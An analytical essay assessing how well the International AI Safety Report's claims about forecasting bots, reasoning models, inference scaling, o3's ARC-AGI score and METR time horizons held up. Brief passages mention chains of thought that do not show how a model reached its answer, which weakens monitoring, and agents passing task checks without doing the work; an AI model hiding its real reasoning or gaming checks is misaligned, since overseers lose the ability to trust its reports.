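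The system slightly outperformed the crowd only on selected questions. The clearest case was forecasts made early in a question's life, when the crowd was unsure (between 30% and 70%) and the system had found at least five relevant articles. On these forecasts, 22% of the total, the system scored 0.240 and the crowd 0.247. Always answering 50% would score 0.250, so neither forecast these questions well.

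The interim report's "match" overstates the result, which Halawi and colleagues accurately described by writing that their system "nears" the crowd. "Expert" is also misleading, because the crowd consisted of the platforms' users, although its combined forecast is usually better than an individual's. The interim report also calls the problems "statistical", whereas Halawi and colleagues studied judgment-based forecasting, which they contrast with the statistical kind. In January 2025 Bengio changed the claim to accuracy "rivalling that of expert forecasters", which is vaguer but still generous.

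Another paper from early 2024, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, gives the original wording more support. The median forecast of a group of language models scored 0.20 and a human crowd scored 0.19, with no statistically significant difference. But the comparison covered only 31 questions, too few to reliably detect a gap of 0.03 like the one Halawi and colleagues found.

In later tournaments on Metaculus, the best humans kept a clear lead over AI until at least mid-2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores of a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots, against a team of ten professional forecasters. A negative score means the professionals did better.

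| Season | Bots' score per question against professionals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The gap grew for much of the first year, then almost disappeared. By summer 2026 it was far too small to distinguish from chance (*p* = 0.935). This applies only to the best bots, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

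The Metaculus Cup, an open contest, is another example of how much a bot's ranking depends on which people it is compared with. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one bot came 33rd out of 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Cup, in the top 3%. But many entrants answer few questions, and the bot also came 33rd among the 54 most active, in the lower half.

Other bots did much better. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows bots in first, fourth and fifth place in the summer Cup on 20 August. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but by 2026 he thought they were close. He works with an AI forecasting company, so he has some interest in the answer, but Wilson's figures support the same conclusion.

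Results on ForecastBench, which compares AI with superforecasters, are similar but less certain. In October 2025 superforecasters still led, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for AI (lower is better). By July 2026 they had probably lost that lead, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, questions what this parity means. Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters see the market's current price. Dominus calculates that none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark had reliably beaten that price, although the leading bot and the superforecasters' median came close. If this is right, a program that copied the price would have roughly tied with both, so a tie between them on these questions is weak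 evidence about their judgment.

The forecasting claim is accurate for December 2026, at least for the best bots, but it was too strong in May 2024 and for at least a year afterwards. AI improved so quickly that the claim became true before any edition had properly corrected it.

### Verdict on the warning

The general warning about benchmarks has also held up. The best agents of 2025 failed at most tasks in simulated workplaces while scores on standard tests kept rising, and Humanity's Last Exam shows that even a new, difficult test can have many wrong answers in its answer key. The early wording, that scores may not reflect practical ability, was hard to refute because it was consistent with almost any result. The 2026 edition's claim that existing tests "do not reliably reflect" real-world performance is firmer, and the evidence supports it.

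The warning was less useful for judging whether scores overstated or understated AI's abilities. Most of the reports' examples are scores that make AI look more capable than it is, which is a good reason for caution about office work or medicine. In mathematics, the same caution was misleading. GPT-5 solved only about 25% of FrontierMath, and Bengio stressed that mathematics tests were narrower than real research. A reader who therefore assumed that AI was even less capable than its score suggested would have been badly prepared for the proofs of 2026.

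## Reasoning models and computation at the time of use

The interim report of May 2024 does not cover reasoning models, because no company had released one yet. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to write out long intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The interim report does discuss related post-training methods. According to the report, many of these methods raised a model's score on a given benchmark by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some raised it by more than a twentyfold increase would have. The methods included structuring a model's reasoning and choosing the best of several responses, which were the main ingredients of later reasoning models.

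Even a simple prompt could make a large difference. For example, large language models could add big numbers accurately once users told them to work step by step. This is partly because a model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. That isn't enough to do a long sum in one token, but the model can write down intermediate results and use them to do the sum in small parts.

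Bengio thought that better post-training methods could improve AI further over the next few years, though a slowdown in training compute might also slow the search for them. He discussed computation at the time of use mainly as a running cost that rose with the number of users. One estimate put OpenAI's bill at $700,000 a day in April 2023. The chapter only briefly covers the idea that a developer might deliberately use far more computation on each question.

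### How developers train a reasoning model

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, less than three months before the cutoff date of the first full report. Bengio called it a prototype and attributed its gains to new training methods and to extra computation while it answered. The model learned largely from its own attempts at problems. In outline, this kind of training has five steps:

1. Developers collect problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics questions with a known result or programming tasks with automatic tests.
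2. The model makes many attempts at each problem, writing a chain of thought and a final answer each time.
3. The program marks the attempts.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that chains leading to correct answers become more likely and the others less likely.
5. Developers repeat the process with a very large number of attempts.

Bengio and colleagues call this kind of training "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". Earlier reinforcement learning, based on human ratings, mostly taught models to follow instructions and hold natural conversations. With verifiable rewards, nobody has to read the attempts or write example solutions, so developers can produce huge quantities of training material. Some recent models learned from millions of chains of thought they had generated themselves.

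The model learns to break a problem into parts and try different approaches. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought first answered "sugar cube", then justified the answer by arguing that a white cube looks dark in coffee. A reasoning model compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues before choosing a coffee bean, though its notes were far from perfect and included the claim that a candle gets "ground down" as it burns.

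Developers can also spend extra computation on many separate attempts at one question and then choose among them. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts is right is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is about 40% for 10 attempts and over 99% for 100.

Making more attempts helps only if something, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests, can pick out the right one. Without such a check, a developer may take the most common answer, which works if the right answer comes up more often than any particular wrong one. But if a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and the same wrong answer 30% of the time, more attempts will make the wrong answer more likely to be chosen.

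### What o1 scored

The clearest comparison in the first full report uses GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. People without PhD-level expertise in the subject cannot answer them correctly even with internet access. Experts with the relevant PhD score about 70%.

| Model | Date | Score on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 33% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 49% |
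| o1-preview | September 2024 | 70% |

Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. If a model guesses whenever it does not know the answer, these scores imply that the three models knew about 11%, 32% and 60% of the answers. This share rose more in the last four months than in the previous eleven.

In May 2024, Bengio wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3 approached the performance of graduate-level experts on questions in these three subjects. This was somewhat overstated, since GPT-4o scored 49% that month. By the 2026 edition, leading models scored over 80%, and Bengio and colleagues described them as better than PhD-level experts on this test.

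The gain in mathematics was even larger. On a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, o1 scored 83% and GPT-4o 13%, according to Bengio. The exam suits this kind of model well because each problem needs a long derivation but has a definite answer. o1 also did better than 89% of human participants on the competitive programming website Codeforces. It was less impressive on practical work, solving 41% of a sample of real software engineering tasks.

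These comparisons do not show how much of the improvement came from computation at the time of use, because OpenAI had also changed the training. A model that has practised writing chains of thought might do better even with short ones. In a later experiment, which Bengio and colleagues reproduce as a chart, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) varied only the amount of computation that a single model, s1, used to answer. With more computation, s1 did substantially better on both GPQA Diamond and a competition-level mathematics exam.

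### What a tenfold increase buys

In the first full report, Bengio cited two studies that measured how ability grows with the computation a model uses on each problem. They found a roughly logarithmic relation, which in its simplest form is

score = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(compute)

Here *a* is the score with one unit of compute, and *b* is the number of points that each tenfold increase in compute adds. The relation is approximate and cannot hold forever, because no score can exceed 100%. The table shows an invented example in which *a* is 40, *b* is 10, and one unit of compute costs one cent.

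| Compute per question | Cost per question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | $0.01 | 40% |
| 10 units | $0.10 | 50% |
| 100 units | $1 | 60% |
| 1,000 units | $10 | 70% |
| 10,000 units | $100 | 80% |

Each row adds ten points. The first ten cost an extra 9 cents per question, but the last ten cost an extra $90, a thousand times as much. Doubling the compute adds only three points.

Returns might diminish in this way if problems differ in how many attempts they need. Suppose that a benchmark has equal numbers of problems that need about 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts. Each tenfold increase in attempts would then add the same number of solved problems.

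Larger training runs also bring diminishing returns, so a developer has to decide whether to spend money on training or inference. It pays for training once but pays for inference every time someone asks a question. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of the largest training runs at about $500 million. A run ten times larger would cost an extra $4.5 billion at the same prices. If it raised the score by as much as spending 10 cents instead of 1 cent on inference per question, the larger run would be cheaper only if users asked more than 50 billion questions.

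At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and they would reach 50 billion questions after asking about 70 each. For a popular chatbot, it may therefore be cheaper to build a better model than to use more computation on each answer. Inference scaling makes more sense for a small number of very hard problems, such as open questions in mathematics, where one correct answer may be worth thousands of dollars.

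### From an extra route to a main source of progress

In January 2025, Bengio presented inference scaling, which means using more computation when a model runs, as a promising addition to larger training runs. He wrote that it "may provide an additional path" if those runs brought diminishing returns, and that it might be a general way to make an existing model more capable, especially in science and technology.

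By October Bengio's view was much firmer. The First Key Update said that reasoning training and inference techniques had "primarily" driven the recent advances. It later made the weaker claim that the advances came "in significant part" from post-training and extra inference, and it did not estimate how much each source had contributed. It also noted that pre-training still mattered, since the four largest training runs up to then had all produced models published in 2025.

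Bengio and colleagues took a middle position in February 2026, writing that improvements "increasingly" came from techniques applied after initial training. Their best evidence is that OpenAI's GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.5 on GPQA Diamond and several other benchmarks, although OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5. OpenAI also discontinued GPT-4.5, even though it had improved about as much as scaling laws predicted. This evidence comes from only one company, and the training figures are estimates, but the result is hard to explain if most progress still came from bigger training runs.

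By then, many developers had adopted inference scaling. This makes a model's abilities harder to measure, because they depend partly on how much computation the model is given. A safety tester who spends $1 on each question may miss an ability that appears at $100. A reasoning model's benchmark score therefore means little unless the tester also states how much computation the model used.

### The price of running models

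Reasoning models use more computation per answer, but the price of a given level of ability has fallen quickly. In January 2025, Bengio compared two models that scored about the same (44%) on the MMLU exam questions. Users paid about $25 to generate a million words with GPT-3 in 2022, and just under $1 with Meta's Llama 2 7B a year later.

This is a 25-fold fall. Bengio also wrote that prices at a given level of ability had fallen by "multiple orders of magnitude", which means at least a hundredfold, so his example does not quite support the general claim. Better hardware explains little of the fall, since the computing power a dollar buys rose only about 1.35-fold a year. Model size probably explains much more. This version of GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and Llama 2 7B has 7 billion, which is also a 25-fold difference. Companies can also lower prices by cutting their profit margins, so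 a price drop doesn't always mean that the models cost less to run.

The price per word is a poor guide to the cost of using a reasoning model, because users also pay for words they cannot see. For example, o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, writes a hidden chain of thought before its answer. If a model writes nine hidden words for each word it shows, the user in effect pays for ten words to get one.

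The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, however many words that takes, is a better measure. A study by David Roodman and Luke Emberson, summarised by Stewart (2026) in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, found that this cost had fallen by about 47% per quarter over the previous three years. At that rate, what cost $1 at the start of a year cost about 8 cents at the end, roughly a 13-fold fall per year, or 2,000-fold over three years. The cost of AI fell four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries.

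If this trend applied to the invented example above, the 80% score that cost $100 per question would cost about $8 a year later and 60 cents after two years. Such price falls make inference scaling much more practical than it would be under the logarithmic relation alone. Total spending may not fall, since users may move on to harder problems as the old ones get cheaper.

The supply of chips also limits how much inference the world can run. Stewart describes another Epoch AI study, by Jason Li, of how many AI agents could run at once on the AI chips shipped through 2027. Li estimates 30 to 60 million for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 1.9 billion for the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro. Companies that want to run the most capable models for a long time on every question will therefore have to ration them.

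Developers can also make reasoning cheaper through distillation, in which a "student" model is trained on the output of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from leading models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reportedly spent about $10,000 fine-tuning a model on output from its reasoning model R1, not counting the cost of pre-training. Distillation helps smaller companies catch up, but it cannot by itself advance the best models, because it requires a teacher that already has the skill.

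### Whether the models really reason

In May 2024, Bengio wrote that the extent to which AI showed genuine reasoning was "contested". He reported a general consensus that AI fell short of human-level reasoning, and warned that a model might reach a correct conclusion about the world without identifying the causes behind it.

Reasoning models changed the evidence on whether language models can reason, but did not settle the question. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 said that some researchers thought language models "cannot perform genuine logical reasoning", partly because adding irrelevant sentences to a problem made the models less accurate. Expert opinion was mixed. The report also pointed out that a model that memorises in some cases may still reason in others.

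The First Key Update contains the most direct challenge to inference scaling. Bengio cited *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), which found that reasoning models could not solve problems above a certain level of complexity, even with adequate computation. Extra compute would therefore not help on such problems. Transcripts of the models' intermediate steps also showed inefficient reasoning, such as settling on a wrong answer early. Bengio concluded that the models' success may depend on sophisticated pattern-matching.

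The study is good evidence of a practical limit in the models of early 2025, but weaker evidence about whether they reason. People also fail at puzzles that have too many steps, and this doesn't show that they cannot reason about shorter ones. Later models may also have a higher limit.

The update also cites a 65% fall in scores on rephrased questions. This figure comes from *GSM-Symbolic*, an October 2024 paper by Mirzadeh and colleagues. OpenAI had announced o1 only the month before, so the figure cannot apply to the reasoning models of 2025. The score for o1-preview fell by only 17.5%, which suggests that the 65% fall came from a different model.

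Some of the disagreement is about what "reasoning" means. Bengio explained in a footnote that he used "reasoning" and "think" to describe observable changes in how models process information, not to imply consciousness or human-like thought. By that definition, reasoning models clearly reason. Whether they reason in a deeper sense is partly a philosophical question that higher test scores are unlikely to settle.

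Bengio cited research that found a model's chain of thought does not always show how the model reached its answer. This matters for safety because developers hope to spot bad behaviour by reading the chains. The problem may come partly from the training method. If a program marks only the final answer, a chain with faulty logic earns the same reward as a sound one whenever the answer is right.

Bengio and colleagues wrote less about this debate in 2026 and more about how reasoning fails in practice. Some chains of thought were irrelevant or repetitive, so users pay for computation that doesn't help them. One study found that models reasoned better in languages with a lot of online material, so the new methods may widen the existing gap between languages.

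### Answers that no program can check

The biggest doubt about reasoning models concerns tasks whose answers can't be checked quickly. In January 2025, Bengio gave the example of medical research, where testing an idea may take months or years of experiments.

A year later, Bengio and colleagues added creative writing, strategic planning and forming scientific hypotheses. If developers train a model on its own output in such fields, nothing reliably removes the mistakes. The next model learns them and adds its own, a process known as model collapse. Researchers hoped to train separate models as judges, which could work if judging an answer is easier than producing one. This is often true. Most people, for example, can recognise a good joke more easily than write one. But the approach was still largely theoretical, and a model might learn to produce answers that a bad judge rates highly.

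A skill learned in mathematics, such as breaking a problem into parts, might also carry over to other fields, such as law, without further training. Experts were divided on whether skills would carry over in this way, and most of the evidence in the 2026 edition still came from mathematics and programming.

Results from later in 2026 are encouraging but do not settle the matter. GPT-6 Astra's physics calculations and the best bots' tie with professional forecasters both go beyond pure mathematics and programming. But a physics calculation has a definite answer, and so does a forecast once the outcome is known, so neither result shows how good a model is at choosing a research programme or writing a novel. Progress on such tasks is also harder to measure, because the lack of reliable marking makes models harder to test as well as to train.

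### Verdict on reasoning and inference

The January 2025 judgment that inference scaling may provide an additional path has held. Bengio had suggested it as an alternative in case larger training runs became less useful, but developers adopted it within a year, while those runs were still growing. The 2026 edition's claim that improvements increasingly came from post-training and inference also held for 2025, though the published evidence did not fully support the stronger word "primarily".

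Bengio's January warning that AI "cannot be relied upon for complex problems" is out of date in mathematics, where AI has since proved results that people had failed to prove for decades. It has not been shown to be out of date in fields where answers can't be checked as proofs can. The question of whether AI genuinely reasons is too broad to test unless the people debating it first agree on what result would change their minds.

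## o3 and other results that came after the writing had closed

Some of the best early evidence for inference scaling came just too late for the first full report, which had a research cutoff of 5 December 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced o3, a successor to o1 that scored much higher. Bengio responded by adding a two-page "Chair's note" near the front of the report, which came out on 29 January 2025.

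### The Chair's note

Bengio wrote that o3 did significantly better than any earlier model on some of the field's hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. On some of these tests it outperformed many human experts, though not all. His chart follows leading models on four tests from June 2023 to December 2024. OpenAI had announced these scores for o3:

| Test | What it contains | o3's announced score |
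|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mathematics problems that take experts hours or days | 25% |
| ARC-AGI | Visual puzzles with a hidden rule | 76%, or 88% with far more computation |
| AIME 2024 | A mathematics competition for elite school students | 97% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software engineering problems | 72% |

The jump on FrontierMath was remarkable, since earlier models had solved only about 2% of its problems. But in the report, Bengio, who chaired the assessment, singled out ARC-AGI, calling o3's result a breakthrough on a test that "many experts, including myself, thought was out of reach until recently".

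He concluded that the pace of progress "may remain high or even accelerate". He also thought the results suggested that giving a model more computing power for each problem could overcome some earlier limitations.

Bengio was more cautious about what o3 could do outside these tests. There was no public information about its real-world abilities, particularly on open-ended tasks, and nothing to confirm or rule out major new risks. He asked readers of the chapters on risk to remember that AI had become more capable since his team wrote them.

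The chart makes progress look a little faster than it was for users, because it places o3 at its announcement date but every other model at its release date. OpenAI did not release o3 until April 2025. Bengio also notes in the caption that o3 and some other recent models benefited from better scaffolding and more computation, so better models account for only part of the rise.

### What ARC-AGI tests

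François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed ARC-AGI to measure how well a system handles a kind of problem it has not seen before. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second, for instance by filling in each enclosed shape. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

Most people find such puzzles fairly easy. They are hard for a language model because each one has its own rule, so knowing many facts helps little. The programmer Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's summary of how slowly scores had risen, from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Anyone extrapolating from those four years would have expected models to take a long time to do well on the test.

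*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), an article by ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, reports that o3 scored 75.7% within the limit on computing costs and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. Both scores come from a "semi-private" set of puzzles, which ARC Prize does not publish.

In *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (2024), Willison reports that the cheaper setting cost $6,677 for the 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. OpenAI did not disclose the cost of the more expensive setting, in which o3 made 1,024 attempts and wrote about 43 million words per puzzle. If the cost rose in proportion to the computation, it was about $2,900 per puzzle and $1.1 million for the whole set. Later estimates were about ten times higher.

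The extra computation added 11.8 points on the semi-private puzzles and 8.7 on the public ones, where the score rose from 82.8% to 91.5%. If scores grow with the logarithm of computation, as the studies of inference scaling found, each tenfold increase added about five points on the semi-private puzzles and four on the public ones. Most of the improvement over GPT-4o therefore appeared even in the cheaper setting. Some of that improvement may still have come from inference, since $17 buys a lot of computation for one small puzzle, but OpenAI had also changed the training.

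OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public training puzzles, which Bengio did not mention. ARC Prize allows this, since it publishes those puzzles for training and tests systems on different ones. But it makes the result less surprising, because o3 had training in the format and a person usually has none.

Other programs had also scored well above GPT-4o's 5%. Maginative's *OpenAI's o3 Sets New Record, Scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI Benchmark*, a trade-press report, gives Chollet's view that the test was close to saturation, with combinations of several systems already scoring above 81%. High scores were therefore more attainable in December 2024 than Bengio's remark implies, although it was still new for a single general-purpose model to reach that level.

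### The o3 that OpenAI released

OpenAI confirmed that the o3 model it released in April 2025 was not the one ARC Prize had tested, and ARC Prize ran the test again. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released o3 scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on its medium setting. These scores were still about ten times GPT-4o's, but well below the 75.7% that had impressed Bengio.

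By then ARC Prize had a harder version, ARC-AGI-2. Chollet had predicted in December that o3 might score under 30% on it even with a lot of computation, while a clever person would score over 95% without training. The released o3 scored no more than 3% at either setting. Members of the public averaged 60%.

A system that had learned to find hidden rules should not have done this badly on ARC-AGI-2, where the rules were harder, so the original ARC-AGI result was weaker evidence of general abstract reasoning than it first seemed. But the ARC-AGI-2 scores date from April 2025 and don't show how the much stronger models of late 2026 would do.

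On two of the other tests in Bengio's chart, later measurements also started well below the announced scores. OpenAI announced a FrontierMath score of 25% for o3 in December 2024, but Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, put the best score at about 10% at the beginning of 2025 and about 25% in October.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified followed a similar course. OpenAI had announced 72% for o3, but the best models solved only about 41% of the problems in late 2024 and over 60% by the following summer, according to figures from the research organisation Epoch AI cited in *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). By mid-October, the best score had passed 70%.

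Differences in method probably explain part of this, because a company can give its own model more computation and better scaffolding than an outside tester would. Even so, anyone who expected customers to soon have a model that matched the December scores would have been several months too early.

### DeepSeek R1

In one sentence of the note, Bengio also cited R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025, as evidence that researchers were successfully reducing the cost of inference scaling. o3's bill for ARC-AGI was an extreme example of that cost.

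R1 also performed well. *The State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Benaich (2026), counts R1 as fulfilling his prediction that an open-source model would surpass o1, which OpenAI had announced only four months before R1's release. In the eight weeks between the writing and publication of the International AI Safety Report, OpenAI announced o3, a much better reasoning model, and DeepSeek released R1, a cheap one.

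### Why the series added Key Updates

In October 2025 Bengio and the lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, explained why a yearly report was not enough. When the first full report appeared, reasoning models were new and nobody was sure how much they would matter. Nine months later, millions of people used them every day, and all the major general-purpose models had been trained as reasoning models.

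Bengio and colleagues argued that people quickly get used to such changes. Abilities that would have seemed startling a year earlier had become "footnotes in product updates", which makes it hard to judge how fast AI is improving. A policymaker who looks only at the latest release sees a small step and may not notice how many there have been since the last full report.

They gave examples from computer security as well as mathematics. In one study, the share of known software vulnerabilities that leading models could exploit at the first attempt rose from below 10% to almost 30% during 2025. Models had also found more previously unknown flaws, with seven confirmed for GPT-4.1 and 22 for GPT-5. A government that relied on the January report for its view of AI and hacking would not have known about these results.

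The Key Updates, which are shorter than the full reports and cover only the areas that have changed most, were meant to fill such gaps. But the first one was already out of date on one benchmark when it was published. According to the official announcement, PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from over 60% to over 70% since the writers finished the text.

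The next full edition came out on 3 February 2026, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The lag between evidence and publication has barely changed over the series:

| Edition | Newest evidence | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | March 2024 or later | May 2024 | Under three months |
| First full report | Early December 2024 | 29 January 2025 | Eight weeks |
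| First Key Update | At least August 2025 | 15 October 2025 | Up to about two months |
| 2026 report | End of November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | Nine weeks |

The first row is an estimate, based on the interim report's discussion of Claude 3, which Anthropic released in March 2024. The third row uses the latest date the Key Update gives for a test score.

Two months is quick for a document that dozens of specialists and government nominees review. A Key Update is not much quicker, and its main advantage is that readers do not have to wait a year for the next assessment. The Chair's note was the fastest response, published less than six weeks after o3 was announced. But it could include little about what the results meant in practice, because almost all the evidence was early test scores.

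### After the 2026 edition

The 2026 edition has no Chair's note about late results, and the results that did the most to make its account of AI's abilities outdated came after its publication. One was OpenAI's solution of the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May 2026, less than six months after the edition's cutoff date.

No Key Update seems to have followed. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources last revised its page for the November 2025 update, *Second key update* (2025), in June 2026, and the page describes that update as the second of two since the January 2025 report. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a paper from November, still cites the February edition, accessed on 21 October. This evidence is indirect, but a new update on capabilities would have been an obvious source for the paper to cite.

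In 2025, a Key Update brought the first full report's account of capabilities up to date less than nine months after the report was published. The second report had received no such update by December 2026, ten months after publication, even though Levent Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. Its newest evidence was by then a year old. Governments also had the July report from the United Nations panel that Bengio co-chairs, which included advances in AI among its seven subjects, according to Xinhua.

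The age of a report's evidence matters more if people are slow to respond to it. When the 2026 edition came out, Bengio said in Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that AI was advancing much faster than methods of managing its risks. His example was an attack in late 2025 in which hackers, allegedly backed by the Chinese state, used Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. He said models' ability to help hackers had grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block such use.

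### Verdict on the note

Bengio's reading of o3 as a sign that progress might stay fast or speed up has held up. His claim was cautious, since he wrote "may", but a plateau would have counted against it, and none came in 2025. The best FrontierMath score more than doubled between January and October 2025, and in 2026 AI proved results that mathematicians had sought for decades. His view of inference scaling and his expectation that the costs would fall have also held up.

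The caution about real-world ability was also right. Ten months after o3's announcement, the best agents still failed most tasks in simulations of customer service and office work. One study cited in the First Key Update found that only 40% of general-purpose language models and 5% of task-specific generative AI systems successfully reached real use.

Bengio had called for urgent research on new risks within weeks and months, but the question was still open in October. By then there was more evidence, including a study in which language models gave better advice on problems in virology experiments than 94% of the experts tested. Bengio and colleagues still described the evidence on biological weapons as limited and contested. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all added safeguards to new models as a precaution, without firm proof that the models were dangerous.

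The note's weakest evidence was o3's ARC-AGI score, the result Bengio found most striking. A specially trained model had reached that score at great expense, and the o3 released to customers scored much lower. Bengio was right about the pace of progress, but he had based that view partly on this score.

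## AI agents and the length of task they can finish

o3's scores showed how well it solved set problems. They gave little idea of how long a model could work on its own before something went wrong, which is the main question for an AI agent, because each further step gives it another chance to fail.

In May 2024, AI agents were mostly a future possibility. Bengio discussed them in the interim report's chapter on risks, as one of the technical factors that affect many kinds of risk.

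### The first measurements

The January 2025 International AI Safety Report cited an evaluation of 77 tasks in which AI agents solved nearly 40%, about the same share as people who had 30 minutes for each task.

This doesn't quite mean that agents could do half-hour tasks. People with a 30-minute limit fail most tasks that need longer, so their score depends heavily on how many short tasks the set contains. The agents may also have solved different tasks than people did.

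The same edition used SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems from real software projects. An agent receives a description of a fault or a missing feature and edits the program, and automatic tests check the result. The best score rose from 22% to 45% between April and August 2024. In the First Key Update, however, Bengio put the best score at almost 0% at the beginning of 2024 and about 41% late that year, which is lower than the August figure. The difference may come from the scaffolding.

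SWE-bench problems are small to medium-sized, so even a perfect score would not have shown that an agent could finish a long project. The January list of things AI could not do included independent programming or research projects lasting several days.

By October 2025, Bengio was describing clear progress in AI agents. Some could plan and finish tasks with many steps, though not very reliably and mostly in controlled environments, whereas a year earlier agents had completed only small-scale tasks in limited demonstrations. Researchers had also proposed ways for agents to divide a goal into parts, coordinate with other agents and keep a memory of a long project.

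### How METR measures a time horizon

Bengio could also say how long the tasks were, using a method that METR had introduced that March. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the "50% time horizon", the length of task that an agent completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Philip Fox, a core writer of the 2026 edition, calls METR's chart of these horizons a key reference for the report series.

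METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each one is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check.
2. It pays skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. They have about five years of relevant experience on average.
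3. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a trial run.
4. An agent attempts each task six times. Staff review suspicious successes, in case the agent passed the check without doing the work.
5. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
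6. The horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter measure.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time people need for the task. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can finish. The people in the comparison also lack context, like a new hire or a freelancer, so someone who already knew the project might need much less than two hours.

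An agent cannot reach a long time horizon by doing many short tasks. METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each do one. A single long task is more like repairing a complicated program in which each fix reveals a new fault.

### Why 50% and 80% give very different lengths

METR's logistic curve can be written as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵏ)

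where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is ½. It is 80% when (*t* / *h*)ᵏ = ¼.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to the forum user tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. These figures imply that *k* is about 0.8. With that value, the formula gives the task lengths for other success rates.

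| Chance that GPT-5 succeeds | Length of task for a skilled person |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5 hours |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 99% | About half a minute |

An employer who needs 99% reliability would therefore get very little from an agent with a two-hour horizon, unless someone checked its work. The last row is only a rough guide, because METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could badly distort the result.

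The curve falls slowly partly because things other than length also make a task hard. If GPT-5 had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its success rate would halve with each extra 137 minutes, and its 80% horizon would be 137 × log₂(1/0.8), or about 44 minutes. Its actual 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, so it must have failed at some fairly short tasks for reasons other than length.

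METR's detailed results support this. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would help only on the tasks with mixed results.

### From two hours to half an hour

The First Key Update said that the length of task the best AI agents could complete half the time, measured by how long it takes a person, had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. Four months later, the 2026 report said that agents could "reliably complete some tasks" that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year before.

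The second edition's figure is probably lower than the first's because it uses an 80% success rate instead of 50%, not because agents got worse. The second figure, half an hour, is only slightly longer than GPT-5's 80% horizon. If so, "reliably" here means failing one time in five, which is more often than most people would expect from the word.

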